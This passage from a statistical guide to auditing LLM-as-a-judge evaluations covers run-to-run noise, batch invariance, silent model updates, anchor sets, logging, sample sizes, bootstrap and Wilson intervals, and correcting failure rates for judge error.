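The remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called *batch invariance*. With it, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. It is slower, though. In a test with a smaller model, a server needed 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work. The server programs SGLang and vLLM now offer a batch-invariant mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the one in SGLang. According to vLLM's documentation page *Reproducibility*, vLLM doesn't guarantee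 repeatable results by default. On a live server, only the batch-invariant mode can provide them, and only with the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. An auditor who runs the judge can use such a mode, but a customer of a hosted model normally can't switch it on.

### One hundred requests, sent again

Zhu and Zhang sent Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus 100 requests to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic task, at temperature 0 and with reasoning off. At least 24 hours later, they sent byte-identical requests again. They had decided in advance that 99 of the 100 rankings should stay the same, but only 78 did.

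Every request got a readable answer, and the model name and other response details were the same on both days, so the technical record showed no sign of a problem. The 22 changed rankings came from 16 of the 25 tasks, so no single bad task explains them. In half of these rankings, only two neighbouring solutions had swapped places.

How bad this looks depends on the measure. The same 100 pairs of rankings give three very different figures.

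| What has to stay the same | Unchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole ranking of ten | 78 of 100 | 0.78 |
| The solution in first place | 95 of 100 | 0.95 |
| The order of each pair of solutions | 4,436 of 4,500 | 0.986 |

A ranking of ten contains 45 pairs, and reversing any one of them changes the ranking. If each pair had reversed independently, about 52% of the rankings would have stayed the same (0.986 to the power of 45). More did because the reversals were concentrated in a few rankings.

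The right measure depends on the use. Someone who only wants the best of ten answers can use the measure that gave 0.95, but should choose it before seeing the results. The 0.986 doesn't apply to an ordinary pairwise judge, because ranking ten solutions at once is a different task from comparing two.

### Overnight change or constant noise?

Zhu and Zhang first called their result "overnight drift", which suggests that the service had changed between the two days. To test this, they sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days, with at least two hours between rounds. Two rounds from the same day typically agreed on 80.5% of the rankings, and two rounds from different days on 80.0%. The original 78% was within the range for a single day, so waiting overnight had made no detectable difference.

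In a repeat over five days in August 2026, agreement was 81.5% within days and 81.0% between days. One day was noisier, at 78%, but nothing Zhu and Zhang had recorded would have let them predict this. They kept the two experiments separate, so similar noise levels don't show that the rankings stayed the same from one to the other. For example, a provider could replace a model with an equally noisy one that gives different rankings.

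The same requests produced similar noise on models from four companies. The table also shows what each service returned as a *system fingerprint*, a code meant to identify the server's configuration.

| Judge | Same-day agreement on whole rankings | System fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.879 | One value throughout |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.850 | 19 values in one day |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 0.775 | None |
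| Mistral Small | 0.740 | None |

For all four judges, agreement between days was within half a point of agreement within a day. The fingerprint didn't help predict agreement. GPT-4.1's rankings agreed in 85.4% of cases when the fingerprint was the same and in 88.4% when it differed, and DeepSeek's rankings changed about one time in eight while its fingerprint stayed constant. An unchanged fingerprint therefore doesn't show that the verdicts would repeat, though a changed one may still be worth investigating.

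A model that rates the ten solutions nearly equal will reorder them more often, even on the same server, so these figures aren't a ranking of the services.

Zhu and Zhang also ran an open-weight judge themselves, with vLLM's batch-invariant mode on. When they sent one request at a time, 98.7% of the rankings agreed between runs. With eight other streams of requests running in the background, agreement fell to 89.3%, about as low as on the hosted services, and disagreement grew more than eightfold. These figures exclude malformed answers. If those count as disagreements, agreement fell from 92.8% to 83.0%, and disagreement grew by a factor of 2.4.

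A working batch-invariant mode should have prevented any effect of load. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still labels the feature as beta, and others have had trouble with it. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, December 2025) reported that none of the small models tested was batch-invariant under vLLM's first version of the mode. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a set of notes by the developer monishver11, describes later failures on Nvidia's L4 chips, which belong to the same generation as the RTX 4090 that Zhu and Zhang used. A similar failure may explain their result, but nobody has shown that it does. Their experiment shows that a busy server can produce this much noise, but it doesn't prove that load causes the noise on the commercial services.

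### Three levels of identity

What an auditor can conclude from repeating a test depends on what they know about the model a name refers to. Zhu and Zhang distinguish three levels of this knowledge and suggest that every study report its level next to the temperature.

| Level | What the auditor can identify | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Only the model name | The results describe the service during the test |
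| L1 | A snapshot or deployment that the provider has pinned | The weights should stay the same, but verdicts can vary |
| L2 | The auditor's own copy of the weights, on known hardware and software with batch-invariant arithmetic | Verdicts should repeat almost exactly, if a test under realistic load confirms it |

A dated model name does not guarantee that a judge will behave consistently, although many careful auditors use one and assume that it does. Anthropic warns in its documentation, which Zhu and Zhang quote, that server changes can cause "minor differences in observable behavior" even when the weights are fixed. Customers also cannot check that a dated name still refers to the same weights. Zhu and Zhang put their own study at L0, although the Qwen model had a dated name.

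Their noise level is probably close to a worst case. All the items were arithmetic tasks, the judge found many of the solutions nearly equal, and a full ranking of ten is unusually easy to change. Norman and colleagues' test–retest figures suggest that judges that give a single verdict can be much more consistent. An auditor should therefore measure the noise on the audit's own items rather than assume the 80% figure applies.

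An audit that needs full rankings can average the ranks from several calls. In a simulation based on the measured noise, Zhu and Zhang averaged the ranks from five calls, and two such averages gave the same full ranking 98% of the time. That figure is probably too optimistic, because the simulation spreads swaps over the whole ranking, whereas real swaps are likely to recur among the same near-tied solutions, and averaging can't settle a true tie.

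### A flip rate of 13.6%

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, changed their pairwise verdicts 13.6% of the time on average. Each judged 29 pairs of responses 50 times. This figure measures something different from the roughly 20% of rankings that changed in the replay, so the two are not directly comparable.

The judges ran at temperature 1, so much of the variation was intended, and the pairs were deliberately close. Most importantly, the experiment shuffled the order of the two responses between calls, so the requests weren't identical. Pure position bias would produce a flip rate of about one half in this setup, but identical requests can't reveal it.

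The definition differs as well. The paper counts the share of calls that go against the majority verdict for that pair. If that share is *f* and there are only two possible verdicts, two calls picked at random agree with probability

$$f^2 + (1-f)^2$$

With an average *f* of 13.6%, repeat agreement is between 76% and 86%, depending on how the flips are spread over the pairs. They were spread very unevenly. The median pair had a flip rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while the worst pair reached 56%. A rate above 50% is possible only because ties counted as a third verdict.

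At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remaining flips to the service, for example to batching. Position bias is at least as likely an explanation if the order of the answers was still shuffled, as it apparently was. One pair still had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0, the rate expected from a judge that chooses by position. An auditor can separate the two causes by repeating the comparison in one order, then separately in the other.

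The paper reports that the majority verdict from 11 calls matched the majority verdict from all 50 in 95% of cases on average. For the less stable half of the pairs, even 50 calls weren't enough to reach 95% agreement. Collecting more votes on these pairs in shuffled order mostly confirms that the judge has no firm preference.

### When the model itself changes

A new version of a judge can move every score in the same direction, unlike this noise. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays, which are marked out of 1,000. A positive shift means the newer model gave higher marks.

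| Change of judge | Average shift (points) | Change in weighted kappa with human marks (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.13 to −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.12 to +0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.01 to +0.03 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain. By comparison, changing the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved no judge's average by more than 9 points. The direction of a shift is also unpredictable. Claude Sonnet graded more leniently after one update and much more strictly after the next.

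Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases. This contradicted Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but not agreement, and so would be missed by anyone who tracked only agreement. The prediction would have held for correlation, which changed by at most 0.03 in every case. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the average score dropped by 133 points while the correlation with the human marks rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, so a team tracking only correlation would have thought the update was harmless.

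*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* provides the best comparison for pairwise and label verdicts. Yang, Hou and Yang tested two upgrade paths: four sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases by the Chinese company MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. Of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring models on three pairwise datasets, only two showed a significant gain in accuracy after correction for multiple testing. Both were between the two smallest Qwen models, whose accuracy rose from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a dataset of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 percentage points.

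MiniMax judges may still not be interchangeable. Suppose the old and new versions are each right on 80 of 100 items, but the new one corrects ten of the old one's errors and makes ten new ones. Accuracy is the same, yet 20 verdicts have changed. If the ten new errors all hurt one evaluated system, the system ranking can change too. The test that Yang, Hou and Yang used compares only the sizes of the two groups of ten, so it would detect no difference here. It also misses modest gains. If two versions gave different verdicts on 15% of the LLMBar items, their accuracy would have to differ by nearly four percentage points to reach significance, even before the correction.

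The two studies therefore don't conflict. A new release may be no better at picking the right response and still judge differently, so equal accuracy doesn't justify combining verdicts from two versions.

### Anchor sets

An auditor can detect such changes with an anchor set. For scores, the calculation is simple. Subtract each item's old score from its new one, and compare the average difference Δ with the standard deviation *s* of those differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% level, the anchor set needs roughly

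$$m \approx 7.8\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

items. Using the same items each time makes *s* much smaller, because differences in quality between the essays cancel out.

Sunkavalli estimated how well this would have worked by repeatedly drawing small sets from the essays already scored, with three calls per essay and version. With 20 essays, the check detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Near-certain detection of the smallest shift, 19 points between the two Opus versions, took about 100 essays. In Sunkavalli's data, *s* ranged from 47 to 104 points. If *s* was 47 for the Opus pair, the formula gives 48 essays for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The number of anchors should depend on the smallest shift that would change a decision.

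These tests involved known version changes. The study's own checks, run on 12 essays at three points in time, showed only that the withdrawn judge was unavailable, which any request would have revealed. The checks were not tested on a silent update.

Auditors can detect a change by comparing the judge's new scores with its earlier ones, but they need human marks to correct for it. When Sunkavalli recalibrated each Sonnet version on 100 human-marked essays, the false drop of 133 points disappeared on average, though an error of up to about 13 points could remain in any one case. Tracking kappa instead of the scores also requires human marks and works less well. With 20 essays, it caught the large Sonnet shift only 77% of the time.

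If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a weekly check will raise at least one false alarm in 93% of years, so auditors should repeat the check with fresh calls after an alarm before anyone recalibrates. A new version of the judge may also score strong answers lower and weak ones higher without changing its average score, which is a reason to include anchors of every quality and plot the score difference for each.

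With pairwise verdicts, the auditor counts how many have changed and compares that with how many normally change between repeat runs. Suppose a judge normally changes 3% of its verdicts. With 100 anchor pairs, an alarm set at eight or more changes would go off by chance about 1% of the time, and would detect an update that changes 12% of verdicts about nine times in ten. The anchors should include some fairly close pairs, since an update may not change the verdicts on very clear ones. Response caching must be off here too.

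### What to log, and in what order to call the judges

When an anchor check raises an alarm, the auditor has to work out whether the judge, the host or the auditor's own program has changed. That is possible only with a record of every call. Combining the lists of Zhu and Zhang with those of Yang, Hou and Yang gives roughly this:

| Record for each call | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| The exact request and a hash (a short code that changes if any byte changes) | Whether two requests were really identical |
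| Time before and after the call, in UTC | Whether changes began at a particular moment |
| Model name requested and model name returned | Whether an undated name has moved to a new version |
| System fingerprint, including when it is empty | Whether the provider reports a new configuration |
| Raw answer, parsed verdict and any fallback rule applied | Whether the parser caused the change |
| Token counts, reason for stopping, status code and number of retries | Whether reasoning, truncation or errors differ |
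| Run, item, response order and repeat number | Whether a call is missing or appears twice |

The last row matters because Zhu and Zhang had to discard a whole day of their study when two copies of their program wrote to the same folder. One round contained 285 requests instead of 100, and 21 of the items had conflicting answers.

The order of the calls matters as much as the record. If an auditor runs one judge on Monday and another on Thursday, a service problem on either day looks like a difference between the judges. A worse mistake is to judge every item with its answers in the original order, then every item with the answers swapped. If the provider updates the model in between, the changed verdicts will look like position bias.

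Interleaving the judges avoids both problems. The auditor can divide 1,000 items into 20 random blocks of 50 and finish each block with every judge, in both response orders, before starting the next. The order of the judges should vary from block to block. Repeated calls should be several hours apart so that they run under different server loads, and the auditor should run the anchor set at the start, middle and end. If one judge changes after the twelfth block, the auditor can still compare all the judges on the first 600 items, which are a random sample of the whole.

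Providers limit how fast a customer can send requests, so some judges will finish a block sooner than others. The program should wait for the slowest judge, and stop if it can't confirm that it is keeping to the schedule. Zhu and Zhang abandoned 618 calls after a faulty check let two rounds run about ten minutes apart instead of two hours.

Interleaving datasets is risky if a judge might be permanently withdrawn before the study ends. Sunkavalli finished the Portuguese essays before starting the English ones, so the withdrawn judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had complete results in Portuguese and none in English. Mixing the languages would have left it with incomplete results in both. When a judge is close to retirement, it makes sense to interleave the judges within each dataset but finish the most important dataset first.

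## How many items and repeated calls are enough, and how should uncertainty be reported?

A confidence interval describes how far a result would probably move if someone repeated the audit with some of its parts drawn afresh. A second auditor could send the same requests again, or also draw new items, topics and human labels, and each addition makes the interval wider. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions of that kind.

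Many published intervals account only for variation between repeated calls. For example, the intervals on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. They separate 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Messing (2026) reanalysed these results in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. When the intervals also included variation from new tasks and from different software around the models, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

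If a different person labelled each item, drawing new items also draws new labellers, so the interval reflects variation between people as well as between items. If the same three experts labelled every item, the interval holds only for labels from those three, because any new items would be labelled by the same experts with the same shared habits.

### Three ways to spend 1,000 calls

Sunkavalli's essay data show how much the choice matters. Suppose an auditor wants to know how much harsher one judge is than the other judges on the same essays. A good essay raises every judge's score, so the quality of the essays cancels out. Three sources of variance remain, in squared points on the scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli estimates 245 for judge by topic (a judge is harsher on some topics than on others), 3,471 for judge by essay (a judge disagrees with the panel about single essays) and 1,877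 for repeated calls. With *T* topics, *E* essays per topic and *K* calls per essay, the variance of the judge's average is

$$\frac{245}{T} + \frac{3471}{TE} + \frac{1877}{TEK}$$

| Topics × essays × calls | Total calls | Standard error, same topics | Standard error, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 125 × 1 | 1,000 | 2.3 points | 6.0 points |
| 8 × 42 × 3 | 1,008 | 3.5 points | 6.5 points |
| 100 × 10 × 1 | 1,000 | 2.3 points | 2.8 points |

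The judge-by-topic component is the smallest of the three, but it accounts for 31 of the 36 units of variance in the first design because the auditor divides it by only eight, the number of topics. Adding more essays on those eight topics could not bring the standard error below 5.5 points, but spreading the same number of calls over 100 topics cuts it by more than half. Making three calls per essay raises the standard error slightly, because the budget then covers only a third as many essays.

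The same arithmetic applies to Sunkavalli's main result, the 219-point gap between the harshest and the most lenient judge. The published 95% interval, calculated by resampling essays, is 212 to 226 points. If the interval also has to account for new topics, the formula gives roughly 203 to 235 points. The gap is still very large, but the interval is more than twice as wide.

These figures can guide planning, but they may not hold for other topics or judges. The eight topics were the largest in the collection rather than a random sample, and the repeat variance is an average over judges whose variances differed by a factor of about six.

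*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, explains that *relative* and *absolute* error also need different sums. Relative error affects a ranking, while absolute error affects the level of a score. If the auditor reports a judge's raw average instead of its distance from the other judges, differences in essay quality no longer cancel out. Adding Sunkavalli's components for topics (836) and essays (13,716) raises the standard error of the first design from 6.0 to 12.4 points.

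### When repeated calls are worth buying

If a new item costs no more than another call, one call per item is always the better use of a fixed budget, because new items shrink every term that repeats shrink. Repeats become attractive when each new item needs an expensive label. The best number of calls per item is then

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\text{repeat variance}}{\text{item variance}} \times \frac{\text{cost of an item}}{\text{cost of a call}}}$$

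With Sunkavalli's components and items that cost 100 times as much as calls, this gives about seven calls per item. Even unlimited repeats would leave the item variance of 3,471 unchanged, so they would shorten the interval by at most 19%. If the auditor measures severity against human marks, noise in those marks adds to the item variance. The typical error after calibration was about 160 points, which puts the item variance at around 25,000, and unlimited repeats would then shorten the interval by less than 4%.

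For verdicts that are right or wrong, an auditor can work out the possible gain from the repeat agreement *r* and the agreement with the labels *a*. If there are two possible verdicts, repeated calls account for this share of a judge's variance:

$$\frac{1-r}{2a(1-a)}$$

If two judges have the same repeat agreement *r*, the share for the difference between them is about (1 − *r*)/*D*, where *D* is the fraction of items on which only one of them is right. The table uses *a* = 80% and *D* = 12%.

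| Variance due to repeated calls | Repeat agreement 97% | Repeat agreement 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One judge's agreement with the labels | 9% | 31% |
| Difference between two judges | 25% | 83% |

Repeats matter more in the second row because both judges find the same items hard, so much of the item variance drops out of the difference between their scores. Wang (2025) found this pattern in models that answer questions rather than judge answers. In most of the comparisons between two models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, random variation in the answers outweighed variation between questions, and averaging several answers to each question made much smaller differences detectable. Repeats are useful for the same reason when an auditor compares two similar, noisy judges on a fixed set of labelled items. They add almost nothing when a judge nearly always gives the same verdict on the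 same item.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging repeated calls. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 1, the variance of a single answer is 1/4, and averaging repeated answers can remove two thirds of it. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it comes from differences between questions, which averaging repeated answers can't reduce. If the host returns token probabilities and the judge replies with a single letter, one call gives the average that many repeats would approach.

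Perfect repeat agreement can also mislead. In a pilot by Zhu, a judge's scores didn't change between two runs, which gives a reliability coefficient of 1.000 however good or bad the judge is. Zhu therefore varied the wording of the instructions. In simulations, the coefficient averaged only 0.865 when it covered three wordings, even for a judge that never contradicted itself under one wording.

For a safety benchmark, Messing similarly projects that going from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error of the benchmark's result by 49%, with nine times as many calls. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, with 120 times as many calls as the original design. Most of the gain comes from averaging over judges, which helps measure a system's safety but doesn't help an auditor compare the judges with one another. An auditor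 making that comparison should use the spare calls to test new items, the swapped response order and other wordings, with repeats on a subset to measure the noise.

### Comparisons that share a question

Formulas for standard errors usually assume independent items. The 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench that Norman and colleagues used come from only 80 questions, about 30 for each. If a judge misreads a question or dislikes the kind of answer it calls for, it may go wrong on many of those 30 at once. With *m* comparisons per question and a correlation ρ between a judge's errors on the same question, the standard error grows by a factor of

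$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is only 0.1, the factor is about 2, and the 2,391 comparisons carry as much information as 615 independent ones.

The value of 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has published one for these judges, but it isn't extreme. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for such clusters on three question-answering tests. The adjusted errors were 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, which has a few questions per text, 1.9 times on MGSM, where each question appears in ten languages, and 3.0 times on DROP, which has about 16 questions per text. By the formula, those ratios correspond to correlations of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

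On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found an average gap of 0.6 kappa points between neighbouring judges. Suppose that on 12% of the comparisons, one of two judges is right and the other is wrong. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error of the difference in kappa would be about 1.1 points. Clustering raises it to about 2.1 points, so a gap has to exceed roughly 4 points to be significant, which is about seven times the average gap between neighbours. All 21 judges lie within a 13.5-point range, so the benchmark can separate the top judges from the bottom ones but can't rank neighbours.

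More votes on the same 80 questions would barely help. As with the essay topics, the auditor needs more questions with fewer comparisons on each.

### Comparing two judges, and then twenty

When two judges have judged the same items, the auditor should analyse the differences item by item. In an invented example, both judged 1,000 independent items.

| | Q right | Q wrong |
|---|---|---|
| P right | 725 | 75 |
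| P wrong | 45 | 155 |

P agrees with the labels on 80% of items and Q on 77%. An auditor who treats the two figures as separate samples gets a standard error of 1.8 points for the difference, and the lead of 3 points isn't significant. But the 880 items on which both were right or both were wrong say nothing about which judge is better. With *D* = 12% as the share of items on which only one judge was right, and δ = 3% as the difference, the paired standard error is

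$$\sqrt{\frac{D-\delta^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12-0.03^2}{1000}} \approx 1.1 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 5.1 points.

In this case, Miller's sample-size formula simplifies to about 7.85 *D*/δ² items for an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% level.

| True difference | Items needed if *D* is 12% | Items needed if *D* is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 380 | 790 |
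| 3 points | 1,050 | 2,200 |
| 2 points | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 9,400 | 20,000 |

These counts are for independent items. For clustered items, the auditor multiplies the counts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, the square of the earlier factor. A pilot of 100 or 200 items gives a usable estimate of *D*.

Kappa and rank correlations have no equally simple formula, but a *bootstrap* works for all of them. It imitates a new draw of items by resampling the old ones:

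1. Draw as many questions as the audit has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn question, keep every comparison, with all judges, orders, wordings and repeats.
3. Recompute every judge's kappa, the differences between judges and the ranks.
4. Do this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

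The second step preserves the pairing and the clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question aren't independent evidence. Auditors who would rather not write the code can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library of established routines for paired and clustered evaluation data.

Twenty-one judges form 210 pairs, so even if all the judges were equally good, tests at the 5% level would find about ten differences by chance. To correct for this, the auditor can use the bootstrap to set a stricter threshold. In each bootstrap draw, the program computes how many standard errors each pair's resampled difference lies from its observed difference, and keeps only the largest value. The 95th percentile of these largest values becomes the threshold for all pairs. For 21 judges, it is about 3.6 standard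 errors instead of 2. On MT-Bench, under the assumptions above, the best judge would then be clearly ahead of only about the bottom six.

Sunkavalli used a related method to test five model version changes. If a new version is as severe as the old one, each essay's score is as likely to rise as to fall. The program randomly flips the signs of the essays' score differences, records the largest average shift among the five version pairs, and repeats this many times. All five real shifts exceeded the level that the largest random shift reached in 1% of repetitions.

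These corrected comparisons also give valid intervals for ranks. If a judge is significantly worse than 2 of 20 rivals and significantly better than 12, its rank is between 3rd and 9th. Readers most need rank intervals when several judges are nearly equal, but in that case the plain bootstrap can produce intervals that are too narrow.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two judges are interchangeable. To show that, an auditor uses an *equivalence test*, setting a margin in advance and checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. Sunkavalli used a margin of 0.02 in weighted kappa. The interval for the change from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 ran from −0.013 to +0.030, which includes zero but extends beyond the margin, so the data showed neither a difference nor equivalence. With *D* at 12% and no true difference, an auditor needs about 2,600 independent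 items for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within a margin of two points.

### Small samples

The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on a normal approximation that fails for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals did poorly as well. The Wilson interval, which performed well, is no harder to compute:

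$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If a judge wrongly flags none of 100 sound responses, the usual formula gives an interval of 0% to 0% for its false-alarm rate. Wilson's formula gives 0% to 3.7%, so a product with a million sound responses a day could have as many as 37,000 false alarms daily.

The small tests by Dev and colleagues look less conclusive on this basis. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 15 out of 16 on transcripts without a violation (Wilson interval 72% to 99%) and 11 out of 16 on transcripts with one (44% to 86%). Its apparent weakness on transcripts with violations may be real, but a larger test is needed to confirm it.

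Small samples are even harder to analyze when the data are clustered. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that intervals corrected for clustering also failed with small samples, and they recommend Bayesian models that estimate how much the clusters vary.

### What statistical models add

Mixed models, the subject of the report by Keller and colleagues, estimate how the judge, the item, and factors such as wording or topic affect each verdict, all in a single fit. They treat the item effects as random draws from a population. The fit also gives item difficulties and variance components.

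The severity model adds little to a comparison of judges when every judge has judged every item. Sunkavalli fitted it in two separate programs, and both gave the same order of judges as the plain averages. The auditor needs a model when refusals, withdrawals or cost have left the judges with different items. The model can then adjust for the difficulty of those items if the judges still have enough items in common.

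*Item response models* go further and also let raters differ in how sharply they distinguish good responses from bad ones. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) apply one in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They gave seven judges each scoring prompt in four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. The chance that response *j* gets at least score *k* under version *p* is

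$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}$$

where θ is the quality of the response as this judge sees it, α is the sharpness of the prompt version, and β sets how good a response must be to reach score *k*.

Choi and colleagues compute two numbers from the fitted model. *Prompt consistency* measures how much the spread of quality within each score changes from one version to another, and they accept values up to 0.10. *Marginal reliability* is the share of variance in the estimated θ that isn't due to estimation error, and they accept values of at least 0.70. No judge met both standards on every criterion. On image tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a marginal reliability of 0.92 to 0.94, but its prompt consistency was 1.0 or higher.

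Marginal reliability depends partly on how many steps the rating scale has. It was lowest, at 0.34 to 0.53, for a yes-or-no rating of whether a chat reply was understandable. When Choi and colleagues replaced three-point scales with five-point ones, it rose to at least 0.90 for every judge. Ratings on a scale with more steps carry more information about θ, so marginal reliability would rise even if the judge were no better. A judge that consistently rated responses by their length could also reach a high value, because θ is whatever the judge responds to. The measure is useful for comparing prompts on the same scale and items.

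### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

A judge's errors carry over into every result that relies on its verdicts. Suppose a safety team's judge flags 20% of 5,000 responses as failures. Its sensitivity is 0.76 and its specificity 0.85, like judge A in the example from Collot and colleagues. Turning around the earlier formula for the reported rate gives

$$\hat x = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.20+0.85-1}{0.76+0.85-1} = 8.2\%$$

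where *p* is the share of responses that the judge flagged. More than half of the flags were false alarms.

The two error rates come from a limited number of human labels, and their uncertainty belongs in the interval. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat x)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat x^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

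with $q_1$ for sensitivity, $q_0$ for specificity, *J* for their sum minus one, *n* for the number of judged responses, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the labelled failures and labelled sound responses. For small samples, they also shift the interval slightly and add a few artificial observations.

Suppose people label a random 200 of the 5,000 responses and find 16 failures. The table compares three ways of using those labels.

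| Method | 95% margin around 8% |
|---|---|
| The correction formula | ±8.5 points |
| The 200 human labels, without the judge | ±3.8 points |
| Labels and judge combined | ±3.5 points |

The correction removes the bias, but the result is less precise than the human labels alone. The formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the most useful thing about them, which is that 16 of 200 random responses were failures. The third row uses that number as its starting point:

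$$\hat x = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the failure rate among the labelled responses, the two *p* are the judge's flag rates on all responses and on the labelled ones, and λ is a weight the auditor chooses to minimise the variance (about 0.28 in this case). This method, called PPI++, gives a poor judge a weight near zero, so the judge's errors have little effect on the estimate.

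The correction formula is useful when the labelled responses come from somewhere else, such as an older test with a different failure rate. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid then, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both places. The number of labels it needs varies widely. In one of their examples, about 200 are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. The judge in that example wrongly approves 30% of bad answers and has approved 30% of all answers, so the corrected share of good answers is exactly zero and the interval cannot extend below it. If the same judge approved 50% of the answers, the formula would require nearly 900 labels split evenly between good and bad answers, or about 700 with three bad answers labelled for every good one. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to find the best split.

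### One calibration for several systems

The formula works with labels from elsewhere, but measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every system can go wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was right. Measured against the known correct answers, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

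| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, one calibration for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate calibrations | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With a shared calibration, the formula subtracts the same constant from both systems and divides both by the same *J*, so

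$$\hat x_A - \hat x_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

When *J* is positive, this correction enlarges the gap between the systems but cannot change which one leads. The raw verdicts underestimated Gemma's accuracy and overestimated Qwen's, which put the wrong model ahead, and the correction then multiplied the error. Mistral's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33, which suggests that the shared calibration came from Qwen's answers. The same calculation reproduces Fiedler's other three comparisons with a shared calibration.

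Separate calibrations removed the confident error, but the interval became useless at a *J* of 0.09. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, so its interval did not include the true lead of 4.8 points.

Fiedler therefore recommends reporting *J* for each system, and the difference between them with an interval, before trusting a corrected comparison. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the systems can share a calibration. On mathematics questions, the two values of *J* didn't differ significantly and the models were practically tied, yet the shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A team that wants to share a calibration needs to test sensitivity and specificity separately for equivalence, with a narrow margin, because two systems can have the same *J* but different error rates. These tests take many labels from each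 system, and a team that has those labels might as well calibrate each system separately.

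## If judges from different providers agree, are they right?

Human labels cost money, so many teams check one provider's judge against another's instead. Companies train their models on different data and with different methods. If their judges also make different mistakes, a conclusion that holds for both is less likely to come from one company's bias.

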